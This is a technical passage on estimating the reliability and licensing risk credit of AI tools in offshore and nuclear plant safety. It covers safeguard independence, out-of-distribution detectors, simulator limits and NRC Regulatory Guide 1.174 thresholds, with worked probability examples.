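Offshore, companies mostly use AI to advise people. In *AI requires a holistic perspective*, Torleif Husebø of Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, distinguishes systems that affect safety indirectly, such as decision support, from those that affect it directly, such as emergency shutdown. Most current uses are indirect, but developers are also working on AI that optimizes drilling, which Husebø considers only a small step from being safety-critical.

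In *State of the art for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2024), written for Havtil, the Norwegian assurance company DNV expects the main difficulty in many cases to be noticing that the AI has gone wrong. An AI drilling program may not raise an alarm in a rare situation that its training did not cover. The crew then has to recognize the danger from other information in time to start a safety function by hand.

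Suppose the shutdown function fails in 1% of demands and the crew starts it too late in 10%, a rate an analyst could estimate with Petro-HRA. The safeguard as a whole then fails in 10.9% of demands instead of 1%. If separate sensors triggered the function automatically and missed only 1% of dangerous conditions, the safeguard would fail in about 2% of demands. DNV therefore warns that introducing AI may require a new automatic safety function, with more sensors and more complicated logic than manual activation. An owner who budgets only for the AI software could underestimate the cost considerably.

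Shutting a system down is not always safe. For example, a drilling rig that holds its position with thrusters cannot safely switch them off during an operation, so DNV recommends an independent control function that can take over. The analyst then needs the probability that this backup fails to take over and the rate at which it fails while holding the rig in place.

Havtil has found companies relying too much on people to watch AI, despite evidence that people monitor automation poorly. In Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, an interview based on a June 2025 conference paper, Elisabeth Lootz says that many developers come from other industries and know little about major accidents. They often assess each AI system without considering how it will work alongside other systems and crews.

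Nobody had reported an AI incident to Havtil by then, but the industry had no criteria for reporting one, so the absence of reports is very weak evidence of safety. Even for ordinary equipment, Bridges and colleagues estimate that companies report about two near misses for each accident, when they should report between 20 and 100. An analyst estimating a failure rate for a drilling program would have no industry record to start from.

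### What the standards allow

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in functions at SIL 2 and above, though the standard does not ban AI outright. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022), which compares the standard with the EU's draft AI law at the time, states that critical infrastructure could not yet use recent advances in AI. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published the technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024).

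DNV considers it unlikely that petroleum companies will put AI into dedicated safety systems in the short term. One obstacle, common to all software, is that engineers have no agreed way to calculate the probability that a program contains a serious flaw, or that the inputs that expose it will occur. They also cannot test every combination of inputs. Strict standards therefore keep AI out of shutdown systems for now. Companies are already adopting AI in advisory and planning systems, for which few standards exist.

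Companies that want to use AI elsewhere have more guidance. Norwegian rules refer to a DNV procedure for qualifying new technology. That procedure deals mainly with physical components, so DNV has added a recommended practice for AI-enabled systems, DNV-RP-0671. In its report, DNV advises companies to qualify the whole system, including its users, because a model that passes its own tests may still need different safeguards.

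Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency publishes guidelines for machine learning in plant safety that separate the quality of the model from the quality of its output and of the system in use. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describes how the three ministries applied the guidelines to seven projects, including predictions of pipe wall thickness and the inspection of pipeline images. A later revision explains how such an assessment fits with plants' existing hazard studies. Such an assessment helps an analyst find a model's possible failures but does not supply their frequencies.

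### Safe AI and safe use of AI

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that engineers focus too much on proving that the AI itself is safe. To prove this, engineers have to choose a simpler kind of model, restrict what it learns or reject any output that breaks a rule, any of which may remove the advantage that made AI attractive. Winther and Fredriksen prefer to design the system to stay safe when the AI fails.

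Winther and Fredriksen describe two ways to add AI to an existing plant. In the first, the plant already has an independent shutdown function. Engineers keep the old controller and add a monitor that tracks the state of the plant. In every control cycle, the monitor selects whether the AI or the old controller acts next. A bad decision by the AI might shut the plant down, but it should not cause an accident, so they call this mainly a reliability problem. The AI could even keep learning while it runs, because the safety case does not depend on how it works.

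LOPA supports most of this argument but adds a condition. The shutdown function may fail each time the AI triggers it, so more shutdowns mean more accidents. If the AI fails three times as often as the old controller, restoring the original accident frequency requires the monitor to catch at least two-thirds of those failures and the old controller to recover the plant every time.

In the second arrangement, the plant has no separate shutdown function. The monitor and the old controller must then keep it safe between them, which requires evidence for three claims:

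- The monitor detects trouble and hands over control before the plant becomes unsafe.
- The old controller can recover the plant from the state in which it takes over.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

If the AI has 0.26 dangerous failures a year, the monitor and the old controller must together achieve SIL 2 performance, failing no more than once in 300 demands, to match the 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ in the earlier table. Under IEC 61511, an ordinary control system can reduce the estimated risk by at most a factor of ten, so the owner would have to build and manage both parts as a safety system. Winther and Fredriksen prefer the first arrangement but consider this one viable for many processes. It depends on the plant changing slowly enough for the handover to work.

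Both arrangements depend on having an adequate old controller. At Yokkaichi the companies chose the column because conventional control had not fully solved the problem, and Bye gives a similar reason for the learned tank-level controller. When the program at Yokkaichi stops, control returns to operators who no longer adjust the valves every 15 minutes. Havtil's *AI and risk in Norway's petroleum industry* predicts that AI will move offshore staff into the same passive role. The processes that benefit most from learned control may therefore have the weakest fallback, unless crews practice running them by hand.

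### When a safeguard is independent

Bridges and colleagues allow an analyst to count two ordinary control loops separately only if each has its own sensors, input cards, processor, output cards and valves. In a podcast on IEC 61511, Ed Marszal of the consultancy Kenexis says that a standby controller ready to take over is not true redundancy. A standby computer with the same learned model would repeat any wrong decision the first one made. DNV does not accept a manual override as independent if its software runs on the same hardware as the AI.

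People can also be shared components. Bridges and colleagues allow the analyst to count a work team only once in each scenario, so a crew that both takes over from a failed learned controller and responds to the high-level alarm counts as one safeguard. The UK guidance adds that operators may come to rely on an aid, such as an alarm they have set to sound when a tank is nearly full, to decide when to stop filling. Failure of the aid then becomes a cause of overflow.

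AI can also weaken a safeguard it isn't connected to. DNV expects companies to use condition-monitoring data to justify testing equipment less often. As with the standby pump, testing the shutdown function every two years instead of every year would double its chance of having a hidden fault, from 0.01 to 0.02. If the controller also failed three times as often, accidents would be six times as frequent, even though the controller and the shutdown function shared no parts.

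A learned controller could also create conditions that the safeguard's designers did not plan for. The UK guidance gives an example of a tank 20 meters high that fills at up to 1,200 cubic meters an hour. The automatic shutoff takes two minutes to stop the flow, during which the level rises by 8 centimeters, so the designers set it to act 8 centimeters below the top. If a controller learned to save time by filling from two pipelines at once, it would double the flow, and the level would rise by 16 centimeters before the flow stopped. The tank would overflow even though the shutoff had its own sensor, logic and valve and worked as designed.

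The failure probability of 0.01 would not apply in that case, because the shutoff would act too late every time. The owner could prevent this by fitting the pipes with restrictions that keep the combined flow below 1,200 cubic meters an hour. A limit written into the program itself would be cheaper, but a bad update could remove it.

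## Estimating AI reliability in rare transients

The advice event tree needs a value for f, the chance that the tool's advice is right. For ordinary equipment, an analyst would look for this value in the operating record, but a tool that diagnoses accidents has almost no record because accidents such as tube ruptures are rare. Developers therefore train and test these tools on simulator runs, and the accuracy they measure applies to the simulator.

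Chen, Bao and Dinh (2023), in *Application of Out-of-distribution Detection for Reliability Determination of Machine Learning Predictions*, note that reliability is commonly defined "under given conditions". A pump's specification lists these conditions, such as pressure and temperature, while a neural network's training data largely determine the conditions that apply to it. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in which the network is used.

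### What the simulator leaves out

Two simulators of similar plants can behave differently. *The Compatible Abnormality Diagnosis Model in the distinct Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2023) compares a generic simulator of a 1,400-megawatt reactor with one for the Barakah plant, which has the same size and number of loops. The level in one tank started from a different value and rose by a different amount, and a cooling-water temperature recovered at a different speed.

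Cho and Lee had no access to real plant data, so they altered one simulator's output to imitate it. They changed the starting levels and rates of change, added noise, and made faults develop faster or slower. When tested on the altered data, a plain neural network trained on unaltered runs chose the right condition out of eleven 9% of the time, no better than guessing.

Accuracy rose to 95% when Cho and Lee rescaled the readings and gave the network the change in each one instead of its absolute value. Sorting the changes into overlapping grades raised accuracy to 99%, though it was 95% when the alterations were twice as large. Trends are more robust than absolute values. But Cho and Lee chose both the alterations and the method for handling them, so 99% is not an estimate of accuracy in a real plant. Their method also compares readings from just before the fault with readings a minute later,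 but operators would not know exactly when a fault began.

Instruments can also fail or drift. In *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data*, Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026) tested a statistical detector that flags departures from normal operation. When they made sensors drift by half a standard deviation, it flagged 1.5% of samples, hardly more than its false-alarm rate of 0.98%. They meant the drift to represent a cyberattack, but an aging sensor could drift just as far. A diagnosis tool would then receive slightly wrong readings without warning.

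Training sets contain few combined faults. *A Composite Fault Diagnosis Model for NPPs Based on Bayesian-EfficientNet Module* (2024) uses a set with six single faults at three power levels but only three combinations, all at full power. A hundred possible faults would form 4,950 pairs, before a developer varied the size and timing of each fault.

The plant also changes as pumps wear and staff recalibrate instruments. In radioisotope identification, where real measurements are easier to get, *Sim-to-real supervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification* (2024) warns of a "huge misclassification risk" when a classifier trained only on simulations is applied to real data. It studies how far a small set of real measurements can correct the problem. Most developers of accident-diagnosis tools lack even a small set. *Machine learning for analysis of real nuclear plant data* (2022) applied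 a simulation-trained model to measurements from two reactors, but the data had no labels showing whether a disturbance was present, so the model's answers could not be directly confirmed.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a tool errs with probability p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no errors occur, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, or about 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error. If one error occurs, it takes about 4,700 trials.

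The trials used to estimate reliability must be independent and representative of real accidents. In *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, Kim, Chae and Koo (2024) trained nine networks at KAERI to diagnose accidents, and all nine were 100% accurate on the kinds of accident they had been trained on. The study used 81 combinations of break size and position. They cut each run into 31 overlapping five-minute windows, each starting ten seconds after the last, and set aside 15% of the resulting 2,511 samples for testing.

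Kim and colleagues tested each network on two or three hundred samples of familiar accidents. They split the samples, rather than the runs, into training and test sets, and neighboring windows share 97% of their readings, so the networks had probably trained on near-copies of the test samples. The tests therefore don't establish an error rate below about 1.5%, as that many independent samples might. Even 81 independent runs without an error would only put the upper bound at 3.6%.

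Thousands of separate simulator runs are better evidence, but they still share one set of equations, one modeled plant and one developer's choice of accidents. For example, 3,000 error-free runs might show that a tool's error rate on a simulator is below 0.001. If there is a 5% chance that the simulator is wrong in a way that would make the tool fail half the time in the real plant, this adds 0.025 to the expected error rate, which is 25 times the bound. More runs on the same simulator would not reduce this added error.

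A test that is easier than the job can also miss large differences in reliability. Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, built a network that predicts how an accident will develop, as a fast substitute for a physics code. They trained it in two ways, and the two versions were almost equally accurate when predicting one step ahead. But over a full 72-hour accident, in which each prediction feeds into the next, one version failed in 9.7% of scenarios and the other in 3.2%. A prediction counted as a failure if it was less accurate than a flat line at the scenario's average.

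### When a fifth of accidents are unfamiliar

Suppose a tool's advice is right 99.9% of the time in familiar conditions and 60% of the time in unfamiliar ones, and that a fifth of accidents are unfamiliar. Then

f = 0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.92.

A developer who tested the tool only on familiar accidents would measure 99.9% reliability. Making the tool perfect on those accidents would raise f by less than 0.001.

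With the earlier values for the operator (b = 0.01, q and r both 0.5), the failure probability rises from 0.010 without the tool to about 0.045 with it. With the tool, the probability is 0.0055 in familiar accidents and 0.205 in unfamiliar ones, so unfamiliar accidents account for nine-tenths of the failures even though they are only a fifth of all accidents. The tool would reduce the overall failure probability only if fewer than about 2.3% of accidents were unfamiliar.

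Operators probably also do worse in unfamiliar accidents, which gives the tool more mistakes to correct. But even if they misjudged 10% of those accidents instead of 1%, the tool would still nearly double the overall failure probability, from 0.028 to 0.054.

### Accidents left out of training

The 60% is an assumption, and it is too high for accident types missing from the tool's list of possible answers. A network that can only choose between a coolant leak and a tube rupture will always be wrong about a steam line break, often with high confidence. Researchers have added detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs, and tested the detectors by leaving entire accident types out of the training data.

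Kim and colleagues used OpenMax with a diagnosis network, which produces a score for each accident it was trained on. OpenMax records the average pattern of scores for each accident and how far correctly diagnosed examples stray from it. If a new pattern is unusually far from the averages, OpenMax moves part of the score to an extra category, "untrained".

Aseeri (2026), in *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems*, measures distance differently:

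1. A network converts the last five minutes of readings into a point in an abstract space. Training pulls examples of the same accident together and pushes different accidents apart.
2. The detector measures the distance from the new point to its fifth-nearest neighbor in the training data.
3. It repeats this as new readings arrive and keeps the largest distance.
4. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the detector labels the accident unfamiliar.

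Aseeri set the threshold using 142 runs of known accidents kept out of training. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the basic method uses the 136th smallest of their distances as the threshold, and Aseeri then adds a safety margin. The final detector raised false alarms on 3.8% of runs of known accidents and caught 83% of runs from unfamiliar accident types. Five versions of the network, trained from different random starting points, diagnosed known accidents with an average accuracy of 95%. Four of them reached at least 98%, so the fifth must have been between 76% and 84%.

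The table gives the share of each accident that the detectors flagged when it was missing from the training data.

| Accident left out | Kim and colleagues | Aseeri |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant leak | 100% | About 100% |
| Tube rupture | 100% | About 100% |
| Steam line break | 38%, 89% or 99% | 36% |
| Feedwater line break | Not tested | About 100% |
| Rod withdrawal, rod insertion, load rejection or letdown line break | Not tested | About 100% |
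| Moderator dilution | Not tested | 9% |

Kim and colleagues tested three networks on the steam line break, differing only in the mathematical function inside their units. All three were perfect on the accidents in their training data, so ordinary testing would not have shown which to choose. The three steam line break results are also the best obtained after tuning a setting, and Kim and colleagues note that developers usually have no data on unexpected accidents to tune it with.

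Aseeri attributes the low figure for the steam line break to its resemblance to the remaining known accidents, especially the tube rupture. Moderator dilution, a slow drop in the concentration of neutron-absorbing boron in the coolant, changes the readings too gradually. The 9% is an average over five networks, and its standard deviation of about 20 points would result if one network caught 44% of the runs and the others caught none.

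Telling an accident from normal operation is easier. Ohemeng and Sheldon's detector flagged 96.6% of samples from the same collection of simulated accidents that Aseeri used, although only 71% for load rejection. But the collection contains only one normal run, so the false-alarm rate of 0.98% was estimated from 302 samples taken ten seconds apart, or about 50 minutes of simulated steady operation. In a plant, that rate would produce about 85 falsely flagged samples a day at the same sampling interval.

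### The detector's branch in the tree

The detector adds a heading to the event tree between the accident and the advice. If the detector flags the input, the tool withholds its diagnosis and the crew continues unaided. Otherwise, the crew receives advice that is right 99.9% of the time in familiar accidents and 60% of the time in unfamiliar ones.

With Aseeri's overall rates, the calculation for the mixed accidents above is:

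| Accident and detector result | Share of accidents | Failure probability on this branch | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, not flagged | 0.770 | 0.0055 | 0.0042 |
| Familiar, flagged by mistake | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.0003 |
| Unfamiliar, flagged | 0.166 | 0.010 | 0.0017 |
| Unfamiliar, missed | 0.034 | 0.205 | 0.0070 |

The total is 0.013. The detector removes most of the harm, but the crew would still do slightly better without the tool. The detector would have to catch about 91% of unfamiliar accidents for the crew to do as well with the tool as without it. If it caught 36%, as with Aseeri's steam line break, the total would be 0.031.

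The network may also misdiagnose the missed accidents more often than average, because the detector tends to miss accidents that resemble known ones, and the network is likely to misdiagnose those too. If the advice were always wrong in the missed cases, the total would be 0.023. The analyst should therefore estimate f separately for the accidents the detector misses.

Aseeri's detector also needs nearly five minutes of readings before it gives its first result. If crews waited for that result before starting their own diagnosis, half would miss the 25-minute limit in the earlier tube-rupture example.

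Aseeri's method mathematically guarantees a limit on false alarms for known accidents. It guarantees no limit on missed unfamiliar accidents, because nobody has a representative sample of them. The guarantee also requires enough runs to set the threshold. With Aseeri's safety margin, a 1% false-alarm target required about 222 runs. Only 142 were available, so the method set an infinite threshold and flagged nothing. Without the margin, it met the 1% target and caught 63% of unfamiliar runs.

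The guarantee also assumes that future accidents come from the same distribution as the runs that set the threshold. Aseeri says that sensor drift, recalibration, plant aging and operators' actions could violate this assumption, and recommends periodically resetting the threshold with recent runs that represent the plant.

### Physics checks

A program could test each diagnosis against the laws of physics before showing it to the crew. If the tool diagnosed a leak in generator B, for example, the program could check whether B was gaining more water than its feedwater supplied. Aseeri proposes giving the detector similar checks on mass, energy and reactivity, which might reveal slow changes such as moderator dilution, but has not tested them.

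If such a check were the only detector, and it rejected half of the wrong advice in unfamiliar accidents but none of the right advice, the failure probability in the mixture example would fall from 0.045 to 0.026. The check would be less effective for small leaks. If 500 kilograms of feedwater a second entered a generator and the same amount of steam left it, and each meter had an error of 1%, the balance would be uncertain by about 7 kilograms a second, so a leak of 5 kilograms a second could go unnoticed.

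A physics check can rule out a physically impossible diagnosis, but it cannot choose between two physically possible ones. Like the check in the microreactor controller, it depends on accurate sensor readings.

### Abstaining when the input looks unusual

Jeong and colleagues show that a model that abstains can leave most cases to a full physics code. Their network predicts a total loss of component cooling water at a Korean plant, and they trained and tested it on 11,000 simulated runs. They measured how far each prediction was from the training data, accepted the closest 37%, and sent the rest to the physics code.

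Jeong and colleagues found no failures among the 202 predictions accepted from their main network, which gives an upper bound of 1.47% on the failure rate. They call this bound nominal because they chose the acceptance rule using the same test scenarios. Averaged over four trained networks, 8.8% of accepted predictions still broke at least one engineering criterion for core exit temperature. The distance measure was only slightly better than chance at identifying those cases. A screen that works well for one definition of failure can therefore work poorly for another that matters more to the plant.

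A control room crew would probably have no time to wait for the full code, and Jeong and colleagues do not recommend their network for real-time decisions. If an advisory tool gave a diagnosis in only 37% of accidents and was right in 99.9% of those, the operator's failure probability would fall from 0.010 unaided to 0.0083, a 17% reduction. A tool that gave a diagnosis in every accident, with the same accuracy, would reduce it by 45%. The tool would also tend to give no diagnosis in unusual accidents, when the crew most needed help.

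### Wider simulation

Developers can make more accidents familiar to an AI system by simulating more plants, faults and operating conditions. In *Domain Adaptation for Fault Detection in Civil Nuclear Plants*, Wood, Montana and colleagues used three plant models: a large reactor, the same reactor with a different power history and faster pumps, and a much smaller reactor. They trained networks on normal runs and coolant leaks from the first model, but only on normal runs from the other two. They trained the networks to represent data from different plants similarly, so that what the networks learn about leaks at one plant can carry over to another.

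Wood and colleagues report that the networks could detect leaks at the plants whose leak data they had not been trained on. This is useful because every operating plant has plenty of data from normal operation. However, all three plant models ran on the same physics code, RELAP5, so they would share any error in how it represents a leak.

*Robust AI for Accident Diagnosis of Nuclear Power Plants Using Meta-Learning* trained a network on one simulator and tested it on a simulator of a different type of plant, used in place of a real plant. It reports that the network could properly diagnose accidents in both. This is a harder test than new runs from the original simulator, but both simulators could omit the same fault combination or instrument failure.

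Simulating a wider range of accidents lowers the share that are unfamiliar to the tool, but developers cannot measure that share by counting simulated runs. Even if they could replay the three tube ruptures recorded at US plants from 1988 to 2020 and the tool was familiar with all three, the 95% upper bound on the unfamiliar share would be 63%. A plant seeking credit for the tool would have to justify a much smaller share by other means.

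Ordinary reactor shutdowns are far more common than tube ruptures, and their records contain real noise, calibration errors and wear. Developers could simulate some of these shutdowns and compare the tool's behavior on the simulated and recorded readings. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the accident results too. Close agreement would support the simulator's treatment of ordinary readings but provide little evidence about a ruptured tube combined with a failed radiation monitor.

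## Deciding how much risk credit an AI tool earns in licensing

An owner can install an AI adviser because it helps the crew, without claiming risk credit, which is a reduction in the risk estimated in the PRA. Risk credit matters when the owner wants permission for a change that makes the plant slightly less safe, such as keeping a pump out of service for longer repairs. The credit offsets the added risk, so overestimating the credit can leave the plant less safe overall.

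Suppose a plant needs an operator action once in 10,000 years on average, and failing to perform it leads to core damage. An unaided operator fails 1% of the time, so the action contributes 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ a year to the CDF. If q and r are both 0.5 in the error formula for AI advice, advice that is right 99.9% of the time lowers the contribution to 0.55 × 10⁻⁶ a year, but advice that is right 95% of the time raises it to 3.0 × 10⁻⁶.

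### Zero, conservative or full credit

With zero credit, the analyst leaves the contribution at 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ however good the tool appears. The best argument for this is the lack of evidence from licensed crews and real accidents. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (Lee and White, 2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators, states that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. That claim is slightly too strong for conditions that a developer has tested, but fair for accidents that differ from those conditions.

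With conservative credit, the analyst uses bounding values from the pessimistic end of the plausible range and claims whatever benefit remains. Suppose about 600 error-free trials show that the advice is right at least 99.5% of the time, and the analyst assumes that operators resist only 30% of wrong advice (q = 0.3, with r still 0.5). The contribution is then 0.85 × 10⁻⁶, and the credit is 0.15 × 10⁻⁶. The tool helps at least this much if the bounds hold, but they may not hold in a real accident if all the trials took place on one simulator. The owner can earn more credit by collecting better data.

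With full credit, the analyst uses the best estimate. If that is 99.9% reliability with q and r at 0.5, the credit is 0.45 × 10⁻⁶. The case for full credit is that a PRA should be realistic. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, repeats a 1995 policy that PRA evaluations should be "as realistic as practicable". Deliberate pessimism in one part of a model can make equipment elsewhere look less important than it is. Many of the error probabilities already in PRAs also rest partly on expert judgment, so rejecting AI credit for that reason alone would be inconsistent. But under the same policy, supporting data should be public where appropriate, which a vendor with a proprietary model may resist.

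A best estimate also has to be a mean, because the NRC compares mean values with its thresholds. Suppose the analyst sees an 80% chance that the advice is right 99.9% of the time and a 20% chance that it is right 95% of the time. The mean contribution is then (0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 3.0) × 10⁻⁶, or 1.04 × 10⁻⁶. The tool earns no credit at that value, although it would earn a large credit at the most likely value of 0.55 × 10⁻⁶.

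### When zero credit hides a risk

The crew sees the tool's advice whether or not the PRA includes the tool. If the advice is right only 95% of the time, the true contribution is 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, but a PRA that omits the tool still shows 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. Omitting the tool assumes that it has no effect, which is cautious only if the tool does no harm overall.

A more cautious form of zero credit counts the errors the tool introduces but not those it corrects. This sets r to 0 in the formula. With q at 0.5, the contribution becomes 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ for the 99.9% tool and 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 95% tool. Real operators would accept some corrections, so these figures are upper limits on the harm for the chosen q.

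Lee and White describe a tool that seems to have little to do with safety. It analyzes turbine maintenance data and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, which shuts down the reactor and places more demands on its safety systems. An owner who claimed no credit for the tool would still need to raise the turbine trip frequency in the PRA.

Regulatory Guide 1.174 supports including such effects. According to the NRC, the PRA should reflect how the plant actually operates, and applicants should check for harm their calculations leave out, such as a heavier burden on operators. A tool that the crew uses during accidents therefore belongs in the model even if the owner seeks no risk credit for it.

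### The example against the NRC's thresholds

Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers changes to a plant's licensing basis, the requirements and commitments under which it operates. It applies to water-cooled reactors like those in today's US fleet. A change has to satisfy five principles:

- It meets current regulations, unless the owner requests an exemption.
- It is consistent with defense in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection.
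- It keeps sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in risk is small.
- The owner monitors its effects.

The NRC has numerical thresholds for the size of a risk increase. A clear decrease in core damage frequency (CDF) satisfies the principle. The NRC will consider an increase below 10⁻⁶ a year without requiring a calculation of the total CDF, unless there are signs that the total is well above 10⁻⁴. For an increase between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the owner has to show that the total is below 10⁻⁴. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase.

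| Advice is right | Contribution per year | Change from no tool | Treatment under the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.55 × 10⁻⁶ | −0.45 × 10⁻⁶ | Satisfies the CDF test |
| 99% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | None | No increase to justify |
| 98% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | +0.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Very small increase |
| 95% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | +2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Total CDF must be below 10⁻⁴ |
| 75% | 13 × 10⁻⁶ | +12 × 10⁻⁶ | Not normally considered |

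The 95% tool triples the operator's error probability, but the NRC could still consider the change at a plant with a low enough CDF. The thresholds apply to the absolute increase in CDF, so the result also depends on how often the plant needs the action. If the plant needed it 4 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, the same tool would add 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ per year to CDF, a "very small" increase.

A defense-in-depth review can flag such a tool. The NRC asks whether a change would significantly raise the probability of existing human errors, or create important new human actions that the owner cannot show to be reliable. Tripling an error probability would be hard to defend, and having to recognize wrong advice could count as a new human action.

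A plant must also meet a second set of thresholds, each ten times lower, for large early release frequency (LERF), the frequency of accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby are protected. These thresholds matter for tube ruptures because such ruptures can bypass the containment building. If every failure in the example led to a large early release, the 95% tool would raise the LERF by 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the 10⁻⁶ limit beyond which the NRC would not normally consider the change.

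An owner might also use the credit to offset a change that increases risk. If longer pump repairs would add 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ to the CDF, full credit for the 99.9% tool would reduce the net increase to 0.85 × 10⁻⁶, below the first threshold. But if the tool is actually right only 95% of the time, the true increase is 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC calls the thresholds indicative and reviews applications more closely as they approach one, so it would probably question a small AI credit that moves an application across a threshold.

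### What regulators have said about AI

None of the main regulatory documents on AI in nuclear plants gives a rule for PRA credit. The broadest US review is a gap assessment that the Southwest Research Institute completed for the NRC in 2024. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute asked whether AI could be used within the scope of each regulatory guide, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether it explained how to evaluate it. It found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories:

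- manual actions that a guide implies people will take
- special computations
- testing before and during startup
- control room habitability under autonomous operation
- periodic testing, monitoring and reporting
- safety-related software
- radiation safety support
- training and human factors

Two of the institute's recommendations are relevant to risk credit. It called for guidance on testing AI systems for rare events, which would help an analyst estimate f. It also recommended that systems detect inputs very different from their training data, as the detectors for unfamiliar accidents are meant to do.

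An NRC working group then considered how to issue such guidance. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports that the group preferred new guidance, such as staff guides or a general regulatory guide on AI, to new regulations, reliance on industry AI standards or no change. The group recommended starting with specific uses, such as online monitoring. Dennis notes that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to judge whether an application is complete. An owner seeking credit would therefore benefit from discussing the evidence with the NRC before running expensive crew studies.

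Lee and White's paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and acceptance by one of the three regulators would not bind the others. Lee and White sort AI uses by how much a failure matters and how independently the AI acts, but they do not say how to quantify the risk. They found no standard specific to AI advisers in control rooms. They suggest that the owner identify the existing standards that apply, look for gaps, and cover the remaining risk with other measures. They would rely mostly on the surrounding system for safety, for example by having conventional equipment limit the AI's outputs.

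Full credit requires a probability for the AI itself, so regulators could not accept it if they took literally the statement that no quantification method exists. They could still accept credit for a conventional system that limits the damage when the AI is wrong.

The NRC held a public workshop on September 15, 2026, on its own uses of AI and on regulatory and technical questions about AI in the nuclear sector. Its published descriptions of the workshop do not mention a rule for PRA credit. The agency's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders) is about using AI within the NRC.

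The Nuclear Energy Agency's RegLab project brings regulators, plant owners and developers together to discuss hypothetical uses of new technology. It runs from March 2025 to September 2027 (OECD NEA, *International Regulatory Sandbox*, 2025). In its first cycle, participants examined a mock case of AI plant monitoring over two workshops. According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, they concluded that explaining an AI's output is not enough where safety depends heavily on it, and that defense in depth remains essential. They also wanted well-governed data that represent the conditions of use. They recommended further work on testing standards and on managing the remaining risk, but did not propose a way to calculate credit.

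No licensee is publicly known to have asked for PRA credit for an AI adviser, though an individual plant's filings could include such a request. The NRC workshop agendas from 2021 to March 2026 list no talk about such a request. In 2025 and 2026, the plant owners Duke Energy and Constellation spoke at the workshops about AI in engineering work, including license renewal. Owners can benefit from these uses without claiming any reduction in accident risk.

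Bye argues that safety and reliability requirements should stay the same whatever technology a plant uses. If that is right, Regulatory Guide 1.174 needs no special version for AI, because its thresholds already apply to any calculated change in risk. However, there is no accepted way to calculate the change in risk that an AI tool causes.

### A procedure for deciding

Until regulators provide a method, an analyst could work through five steps:

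1. Calculate the harm alone, with r set to 0, and compare it with the thresholds. If the increase is too large, change the tool or do not install it.
2. Check for a net benefit with pessimistic values for the advice and the operators.
3. Vary the assumptions, first one at a time and then together.
4. Claim no more than the benefit that remains in the worst reasonable case.
5. Decide before installation what to monitor and what would end the credit.

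In the example, the pessimistic values of 99.5% reliability and q = 0.3 give an increase in CDF of 0.35 × 10⁻⁶ from harm alone. If 2% of accidents are unfamiliar and the advice is right in only 60% of those, the increase is about 0.9 × 10⁻⁶. Both increases are below 10⁻⁶, so the CDF thresholds would not rule out installing the tool. But in the second case the operator's error probability nearly doubles, which the owner would have to address under defense in depth.

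The next table covers steps 2 and 3. Each row after the first changes one assumption from the pessimistic values. Reliability here means accuracy in familiar accidents, and the entries are contributions to the CDF in units of 10⁻⁶ a year. The tool earns credit only where the entry is below 1.0.

| Assumption | 99.5% reliability | 99.9% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic values (q = 0.3, r = 0.5) | 0.85 | 0.57 |
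| Operators accept all wrong advice (q = 0) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Operators accept fewer corrections (r = 0.3) | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| Operators lose practice (b = 0.015) | 1.10 | 0.82 |
| 2% of accidents are unfamiliar | 1.40 | 1.13 |

At 99.5% reliability, any one of these changes removes practically all the credit. At 99.9%, only the unfamiliar accidents do. A detector that withholds advice in unfamiliar accidents could restore the credit. With the detection and false-alarm rates Aseeri measured on simulated accidents, the last value in the table would fall from 1.13 to 0.69. If the advice were always wrong in the unfamiliar accidents the detector missed, the value would still be only 0.83. But if operators also accepted fewer corrections (r = 0.3), the value would be 1.02 and the credit would disappear.

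On these figures, the owner could install the 99.9% tool with the detector and include it in the PRA, but should not yet claim credit for it. The most useful next study would measure r by giving correct advice to crews who have misdiagnosed a difficult fault. If the study found that r is at least 0.5, a credit of about 0.15 × 10⁻⁶ would be reasonable.

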